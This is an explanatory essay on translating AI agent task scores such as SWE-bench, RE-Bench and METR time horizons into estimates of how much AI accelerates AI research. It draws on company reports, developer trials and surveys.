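# Translating autonomous task scores into estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

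## What a task score measures and what a claim of acceleration asserts

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The leading AI companies now use their own models for a growing part of this work. If that speeds up the work, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up again, so governments, forecasters and the companies want to know how large the effect is.

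A task score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take many steps in a row) completes without human help. A claim of acceleration is a statement about the speed of research, such as that AI has made a company's progress twice as fast. Task scores are easy to repeat and compare, so people often use them to estimate how much AI speeds up research, but there is no agreed method for doing this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

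A small change in wording can substantially change a claim about acceleration. In autumn 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the limit to well-defined tasks, summarizing the finding as Anthropic developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Neither statement specifies how much AI contributed, and a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. According to Lorica, METR tentatively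 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

### How a task test produces a number

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built one of the best-known tests of this kind. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only changes that resolved a reported problem and made at least one failing automated test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. For each task, the agent receives the problem report and the project's code and has to produce an edit. A program then applies the edit and runs tests that the agent never sees. Some are tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that nothing else broke. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96%.

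By early 2026, the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI had chosen from the original SWE-bench with the help of software engineers. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, called a function by a name that the problem report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. OpenAI also got every leading model it probed to reproduce pieces of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. A score therefore depends on the grader and the training data as well as skill, and near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may have little to do with skill.

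SWE-bench covers ordinary software repair. RE-Bench is closer to AI research, with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. Solutions to these problems vary in quality, unlike bug fixes, which either work or fail. The grader therefore scores them on a scale, and testers who need a pass-or-fail result have to choose a threshold.

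A percentage is hard to carry from one test to another, because 80% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones are different achievements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a common scale, the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. They pooled the RE-Bench problems with 97 other software tasks and 66 single-step ones. The shortest takes a person about a second (which of these files is likely to contain a password?) and the longest around 30 hours. People with the relevant expertise worked through most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts, and AI agents then tried the same tasks. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve that ties the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

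P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had an h of about 50 minutes. That means it solved about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes. It does not mean that the model worked for 50 minutes, or that it saved anyone that much time. Demanding 80% reliability cut the horizons to roughly a fifth.

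The number is also less precise than it looks. In a March review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that the whole scale rests on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

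Each task in these tests has to be a self-contained unit that a stranger can finish within a time limit. Kwa and colleagues note that such tasks usually need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a project. They use "context" to mean what an experienced employee knows that isn't in the instructions, such as past bugs in the same code or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair.

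### What AI research consists of

Toner and colleagues divide the work between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve resources. The workshop report also ranks four kinds of work roughly by how hard they seem to automate. Software and hardware engineering seems easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and finally strategy and leadership.

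SWE-bench is on the lowest rung, and RE-Bench partly covers the next. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for either of the top two. Part of the reason is that a realistic test of research judgment would need the code, data and records of past experiments that companies keep private, and someone would still have to judge whether the resulting idea was good.

METR has since begun to test judgment. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the suite's successor in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the addition of far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations,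 and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress on tasks that a program can check remained exponential, so a high score on those tasks is weak evidence about the upper rungs.

All four rungs also depend on computing power, or compute. AI experiments usually involve training or running a model on many chips. A team that designs and codes experiments twice as fast can complete twice as many only if it has the chips to run them. Toner and colleagues list compute among the bottlenecks that could hold back automated research. A task test comes with whatever machine it needs, so its score doesn't reflect this limit.

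### The chain from score to progress

Three quantities lie between a task score and AI progress speedup: time saved, researcher uplift, and research speedup, in that order. Each step in this sequence requires information that the previous number does not contain.

Estimating time saved from a task score requires information that rerunning the benchmark would not provide. One has to know how staff spend their time and how much of their work resembles the test. One also has to know how long people would have taken to do the same tasks themselves, and how long they now spend writing instructions, checking the output and repairing failures.

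Saved hours raise a researcher's output only when they go into something useful. Researcher uplift is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Calculating it from time saved requires knowing what share of the job AI has sped up, how people use the freed hours, and how valuable the extra output is. For example, twice as much code helps little if the team was short of ideas. Researcher uplift is broader than coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI raises the useful code produced per hour spent on coding.

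Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same compute. Labor is only one input to that progress, so linking labor to research speedup requires a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of several inputs. Measuring the labor input by itself is still useful, according to *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, because the figure then reflects how capable the AI is, regardless of the supply of chips.

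The last quantity, AI progress speedup, covers the overall growth of capabilities. Some of that growth comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not produce by themselves. Estimating this speedup therefore requires knowing what share of progress comes from better algorithms.

Estimates of how much AI has accelerated work at a single company can differ widely depending on what they measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note that gives a personal view and not METR's, starts from that figure and arrives at a researcher uplift of about 2.8, assuming that coding used to fill half of the job, that the new code is as good as the old and that nothing else got faster. Kwa then uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research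 to convert 2.8 into a research speedup of about 1.8, with compute held constant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes the same formula and a rough guess that two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, which would make the AI progress speedup about 1.5. All four numbers would describe the same company in the same quarter, and any of them could be quoted as the amount by which AI had accelerated the work.

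### What "four times more productive" can mean

In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical document on its model Claude Mythos Preview that mentioned a staff survey and a productivity uplift of about four times. The Redwood Research essay responds to that one figure. Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell what it referred to, and the essay separates four notions.

Serial labor acceleration, also called researcher uplift, is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI for the company to find this exactly as good as its present situation. The speedup applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

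Parallel labor acceleration measures acceleration in headcount instead of speed. The company again gives up AI, but it grows X times larger, and the new staff have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current staff, including knowledge of the company. X is the value at which the company would be indifferent between this trade and keeping AI at its current size.

Current work acceleration is how many times longer the staff would take to repeat exactly the tasks they finished last week if they had no AI.

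The fraction of work done by AI could be, for example, the percentage of lines of code that AI wrote. Greenblatt thinks this fraction is hard to convert into any of the other three, partly because people spend time learning enough to direct the AI, and it is unclear whose work that is.

The choice among them matters a lot. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labor acceleration with Mythos was about 1.55. According to the essay, a true value of four would be grounds for expecting automated research years earlier.

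METR also distinguishes speed from value, and this distinction applies across the list above. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, and their mix of tasks changes. In a May note on this change, METR (2026) defines three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the tasks people would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the tasks they do now, which is the same as Greenblatt's current work acceleration. Uplift in value compares what the work is worth before and after AI, with people free to rearrange their time.

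In METR's example, an engineer with an eight-hour day used to write four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The old list now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still gives half the day to each activity, the new list has four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours before, so the gain on the new list is 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. The first measure leaves out the benefit of shifting toward work that AI has made faster, and the second counts the extra pull requests as though the engineer would have written them even when each took an hour. This ordering holds if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps them with each task, but neither can be safely assumed in a real office.

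METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Its report on a survey of technical workers gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the academic's work goes no faster. The speed gain for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the website is only modestly useful. To measure value, METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. It also asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to parallel labor acceleration for one person.

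### One team, several answers

The differences are easy to compute for a hypothetical team of ten people who each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. Before AI, they spent 200 of those hours on coding and 200 on everything else, including choosing experiments, reading results and talking to each other. Now AI agents write all the code, and the people only specify and check it, which takes a tenth of the time they used to spend coding. The other work takes as long as before.

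The value of a week's work is the square root of (code × other work), the formula METR uses for its engineer. With that formula, an even split of hours is best however fast coding becomes, so the team still spends 200 hours on each. It produces ten times as much code as before and the same amount of other work. The question about headcount also requires assuming that, without AI, each doubling of the staff would raise the value of a week's work by half. Compute stays fixed, and these numbers cover only labor.

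| Question about the team | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much more code does an hour of coding yield? (coding uplift) | 1 ÷ 0.1 | 10 times |
| How much faster would the old workload go? (uplift on old tasks) | 400 ÷ (20 + 200) | 1.8 times |
| How much longer would last week's work take without AI? (uplift on new tasks, current work acceleration) | (2,000 + 200) ÷ 400 | 5.5 times |
| How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to create the same value? (uplift in value, serial labor acceleration) | √10 | 3.2 times |
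| How much larger would the team have to be, without AI, to create the same value? (parallel labor acceleration) | 2.84 doublings | 7.2 times |
| What share of last week's work did AI do, in hours of human effort replaced? | 1,800 ÷ 2,200 | 82% |

The share in the bottom row depends heavily on what one counts. Measured in lines of code, it is 100%, because the agents write all the code. Measured in hours, for coding alone, it is 90%, because last week's code would have taken 2,000 hours to write by hand and the staff worked 200.

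If AI does 90% of the coding and people do the remaining tenth, the same people can get ten times as much coding done. The team as a whole speeds up by much less, because coding was only half of its old job. On the old workload, the team could at most double its speed, even if coding took no time. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole process can get.

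The inference still fails when AI does 90% of all the work. If agents improve until coding goes 19 times as fast, last week's work would have taken 4,000 hours by hand, 3,800 for coding and 200 for everything else. The staff worked 400 hours, so AI's share is exactly 90%. Repeating that work without AI would take ten times as long, but the value of a week's work has risen only by a factor of the square root of 19, or about 4.4. The team would never have written most of that code by hand, and the tenth experiment script of the week is worth less than the first. A 90% share would amount to a tenfold serial acceleration only if the team would have chosen the same tasks without AI, given ten times the hours.

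Having ten times as many staff helps less than having staff who work ten times faster. One person working at ten times the speed can do ten people's jobs one after another and finish at the same time as the ten. But when each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten people cannot run the tenth before the ninth has finished, and they also have to keep one another informed. If each doubling of the invented team's staff multiplies the value it creates by 1.5, as assumed, ten times the staff would create about 3.8 times the value, while a tenfold gain in speed would create ten times the value. The 1.5 figure is made up, but there is little doubt that multiplying staff adds less value than multiplying speed by the same amount. Greenblatt calls a parallel acceleration of X "much less useful" than a serial one. METR therefore expected its survey respondents to name more copies of themselves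 than months of extra work, but found no clear sign that they did.

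## From the share of tasks solved to time saved

A researcher who hands a task to an AI agent still has to write instructions and check the result. If the result is wrong, the researcher has to do the task by hand after all. The simplest conversion from a task score to time saved uses only these facts. Let H be the minutes the task takes by hand, r the minutes spent instructing the AI and checking its work, and p the probability that the AI succeeds. The researcher always spends r and, with probability 1 − p, also spends H. The expected time is therefore

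r + (1 − p)H

and the speedup is H divided by this sum.

Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task that takes a person an hour, and the person redoes the task by hand when the AI fails. If instructing the AI and checking its work take 10 minutes, the expected time is 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes, a speedup of about 2.7. If they take 30 minutes, the expected time is 42 minutes and the speedup is only about 1.4, although the AI's score is the same.

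| Success rate | Speedup when r = 10 | Speedup when r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 2.0 |

However good the AI gets, the speedup cannot exceed H/r. The AI saves time only if p is greater than r/H.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applied a formula of this kind to 220 knowledge-work tasks. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, by their own estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. But an expert took 109 minutes to review its work, and graders preferred it to the human version only 39% of the time. If the professional reviewed each result and redid the other tasks from scratch, the speedup fell to 1.12. If the professional instead asked for new attempts until one was good enough, it was 1.39. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as a person, but graders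 preferred its work only 12.5% of the time, and a professional who relied on it would have lost time.

Assuming a full redo whenever the human version was better is pessimistic. Other experts who reviewed the losing GPT-5 work most often judged it acceptable but weaker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore varies the time needed to fix a failure from zero to that of a full redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. At the upper end, almost all of the remaining time is the 109 minutes of review.

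The formula also assumes that no time is lost waiting for the AI, that checking takes equally long whether the AI succeeded or failed, and that a failed attempt neither helps nor hinders the person who takes over. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) questioned whether failures stay equally easy to fix as AI improves. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix. METR suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs to measure the human time that a benchmark leaves out.

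The most important assumption is that the researcher notices every failure.

### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who spends 10 minutes instructing and checking the AI on each one-hour task, misses half of its failures. The researcher then redoes only 10% of the tasks, so the measured average time falls from 22 minutes to 16 and the apparent speedup rises from 2.7 to 3.8, even though the checking is worse. If each missed failure later takes c minutes to fix, the real average is 16 + 0.1c minutes. At five hours per failure, that is 46 minutes, a speedup of 1.3. Above 440 minutes per failure, the researcher would have been faster without AI. A bug that spoils an experiment unnoticed can easily take that long to fix, because the team has to repeat the run and revisit whatever it concluded from it.

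Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment with management consultants. The experimenters deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI. But only 60.0% of the consultants with GPT-4 and the overview got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Using AI was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

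How carefully people check depends partly on how much they trust the AI. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up the nine figures in a financial brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one set of drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the instructions' time values, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later damage. A model following stated time values is only indirect evidence about people, but AI reviewers now do some of the checking themselves. Anthropic uses one on its own code and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past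 incidents on its website.

If nobody checks the work, the success rate has to be very high. Ignoring the time for instructions, unchecked work saves time only when (1 − p)c is less than H. For a one-hour task where a failure wastes 50 hours, p has to exceed 98%. METR's January note also gives a figure of 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult. A time horizon at 50% reliability therefore does not show which tasks a researcher can delegate without checking the results.

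Rare failures that take a long time to fix can also cause delays that don't show up in an average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and wait for human attention. In their formula, the average wait depends on both the average work per task and how much it varies. Suppose a task arrives every 75 minutes on average and takes exactly an hour by hand. The average wait before someone starts on it is then two hours. If AI cuts the work to 10 minutes, but 5% of tasks need another ten hours of repairs, the average work per task falls to 40 minutes while the average wait rises to almost four and a half hours. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a benchmark score does not translate directly into their model's inputs, which are review time, the rate of missed errors and the time spent on rework.

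### Passing tests and being accepted

Even a researcher who catches every failure needs the right value of p, and a benchmark's success rate may overestimate it. For example, a program's maintainers may reject a change that passes every SWE-bench test.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often project maintainers would reject AI-written code that passes the benchmark's tests. (A PR is a pull request, and merging one adds it to the project's code.) METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems without being told which solutions came from an AI. Five models wrote these solutions, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

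Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted 68%. METR treated 68% as the equivalent of a perfect score, so a model whose solutions maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the program or did not really fix the problem.

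The difference is larger on the time-horizon scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems when its solutions only had to pass automated tests, but about 8 minutes when maintainers had to accept them. METR considers it well established that tests greatly overstate the horizon. It found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, and that result largely disappeared when it looked only at the best models of their time.

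Lowering p by 24 points, from 0.80 to 0.56, would reduce the speedup on the one-hour task from 2.7 to 1.6 with 10 minutes of instructing and checking, and from 1.4 to 1.1 with 30 minutes. This assumes that every rejected solution has to be redone, but some need only tidying. If the additional 24% of solutions that are rejected each took 15 minutes to repair instead of an hour to redo, the speedup with 10 minutes of instructing and checking would be 2.3. METR did not time such repairs, but it asked the maintainers how close each solution was to being acceptable. Even when METR counted every solution rated more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores, so the remaining work was often more than cosmetic.

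The study also gave each model a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR says better prompting might remove many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. We also can't infer the size of the gap for current models from its size in late 2025.

Tests can also be too strict, which OpenAI attributes to developers having written them to check one specific change. In a small review of solutions that had failed the tests, METR found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit found flaws far more often, but it covered problems that its model had repeatedly failed, and faulty tests are likely to be more common among those.

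Using real merge decisions instead of tests creates different problems. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from AI agents and includes a manual review of 717. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and another 33.1% had no visible reason. Acceptance is ambiguous too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged most pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nearly half only after people had revised them. The formula should include the time spent on those revisions, which a count of merged pull requests leaves out.

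### What a researcher's week contains

The success rate also depends on which tasks one counts. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that about 90% of the benchmark's problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The problems also have unusually clear descriptions, because the people who assembled the benchmark removed the vague ones.

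Developers ask AI agents for a much wider range of things than this type of benchmark tests. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, but they made up well under half of the requests in sessions with at least three messages from the user. Much of the rest was planning, reviewing changes, running programs and answering questions about the code. Other collections of sessions had different mixes again, so there is no single realistic set of weights for the task types. These users were software engineers, and an AI researcher's work would differ further from the benchmark.

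Task length matters as much as task type, because a score usually counts every task equally, however long it takes. Suppose a researcher has eight tasks that take 15 minutes each and two that take five hours each. The AI succeeds at all the short tasks and fails at both long ones, so it scores 80%, but the short tasks account for only 2 of the 12 hours. If instructing and checking take a sixth of each task's length, as in the example with r = 10, the researcher spends 2 hours on that and 10 hours redoing the long tasks. That adds up to 12 hours, the same as without AI. The formula gave a speedup of 2.7 for the same score because it assumed that failed tasks were no longer than successful ones.

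A researcher who could predict which tasks the AI would fail would hand over only the short ones and finish in 10 hours and 20 minutes, a speedup of about 1.2. Knowing when to use AI therefore saves time, but a benchmark in which the AI attempts every task doesn't measure this benefit.

Finally, tests come with instructions, which somebody has to write in ordinary work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 shortened prompts that left out details such as where to find certain data or how to approach the task, and experts rated its work lower. A researcher can avoid that loss by writing fuller instructions, but writing them adds to r.

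### Scores from AI that worked too little

There is also a good argument that many scores are too low. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a spring 2026 blog post by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, says that tests often give AI agents too little labor, meaning computation spent on the task. A fair test, in their view, would let an agent continue until its performance stops improving or it has cost more than a person would.

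Several benchmarks fall well short of that. Each of WeirdML's 19 unusual machine-learning problems would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt. On PaperBench, which tests the ability to reproduce published research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four, even though longer runs tend to do better. On RE-Bench, METR's own staff expected scores to level off as agents made more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

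Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents with a large budget studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

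The value of extra attempts depends on whether a program or the researcher has to find a correct one. In the one-hour task, with r = 10 and an AI that succeeds half the time, one attempt gives a speedup of 1.5. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If a program can identify a correct attempt, the researcher still spends only 10 minutes and the speedup rises to 4.4. If the researcher has to spend 10 minutes on each attempt until one is right, the speedup is 2.7. Both four-attempt figures are too high if the attempts tend to fail together, as they will when the instructions omit something essential.

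The argument is therefore strongest for problems like those in RE-Bench, where the agent can see its score as it works. There, a benchmark with a small budget may well understate p. When work needs a maintainer's approval or a researcher's judgment, each extra attempt also has to be checked, and the pass rate on automated tests may still overstate p. AI research includes both kinds of work, so it is wrong to assume that scores always err in the same direction.

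### Anthropic's internal results

Companies can avoid some of these problems by running tests on their own work. Anthropic's June essay contains three widely quoted results of this kind, but none of them measures how much AI speeds up research.

In a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52 compares the program's running time before and after the changes and does not measure human hours. Anthropic does not report how long a person would need to reach the same result, so H is unknown. Anthropic also warns that the gain depends heavily on how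 inefficient the starting code was, and that it is not a speedup of real training. Gains of this size in the code for real experiments would benefit research greatly, because the same chips could run many more experiments, but engineers have usually tuned that code already.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds in its employees' working sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Unlike a benchmark, this measure uses real tasks in the proportions that staff bring to Claude. However, it covers only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude. A separate Claude model judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without needing corrections, so a mistake discovered a week later might not count. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of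 training jobs, work that would normally take two to three days. But converting the 76% success rate into a speedup requires the average H and r across all the sessions, which one example cannot provide.

In February, METR (2026) tried to estimate the missing times for its own staff by having a language model judge, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven people, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave factors between about 1.5 and 13. METR regards these as soft upper bounds on the true gain, because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did and staff used Claude where they expected it to help. METR also points out that a high success rate in transcripts is weak evidence about the tasks that people never hand over.

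To test judgment, Anthropic selected 129 moments from research sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

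All of these were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgment, as Anthropic itself says. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would come out ahead overall only if more than about two thirds of a researcher's decisions were bad. The test also counts a slightly better suggestion the same as one that would have saved a week, so even a fair sample of decisions would not show how much time the better suggestions save.

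## What trials and staff surveys say about AI speedup

Researchers can measure the speedup directly, instead of converting a task score, by timing people as they do some of their ordinary work with AI and some without it. The recorded time includes instructing the AI and checking and repairing its work, so nobody has to estimate those separately. Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps, which takes far less work. In early 2025, METR did both with the same group of programmers and got opposite answers.

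### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each issue then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

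Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more done, for example by writing wordier code. Listing the issues before random assignment avoided this problem, because using AI could not add issues to the list.

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

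These percentages are changes in time, while most other figures for AI speedup are ratios of speed. Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, and taking 20% less time means working at 1.25 times. The developers therefore thought AI helped when it slowed them down, and they overestimated their speed with it by a factor of about 1.5. They were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longer, as their time forecasts for each issue had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

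Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle.

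Being allowed to use AI slowed the developers down, even though they could have chosen not to use it. They must have often misjudged when it would waste time, or preferred an easier way of working to a faster one, as some of their comments suggest.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to new or unfamiliar code, where AI might already have saved a lot of time. They also expected more reliable models to speed up even these developers. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured remains more relevant, because METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people and the same quantity.

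### Why the trial could not simply be repeated

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups therefore worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

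METR thinks both numbers are probably too low, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

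Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and cuts the other two to 24 minutes each. All ten then take 29.6 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.35. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, METR observes only the 10% saving, a speedup of 1.11. The trial misses the tasks on which AI helps most, and it misses more of them as AI improves.

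METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran AI agents often switched to something else while an agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, assumes effects for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions chosen to favor a high speedup, its estimate is about 20%. This suggests that selection isn't necessarily hiding a very large effect, but the estimate depends on guesses about tasks that nobody timed.

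Kwa cites the refusals as one reason to doubt that AI leaves important work almost unaffected. They show that developers like working with AI and believe it helps, but not necessarily that it speeds them up much. Developers in the first trial also believed AI helped, and many kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down.

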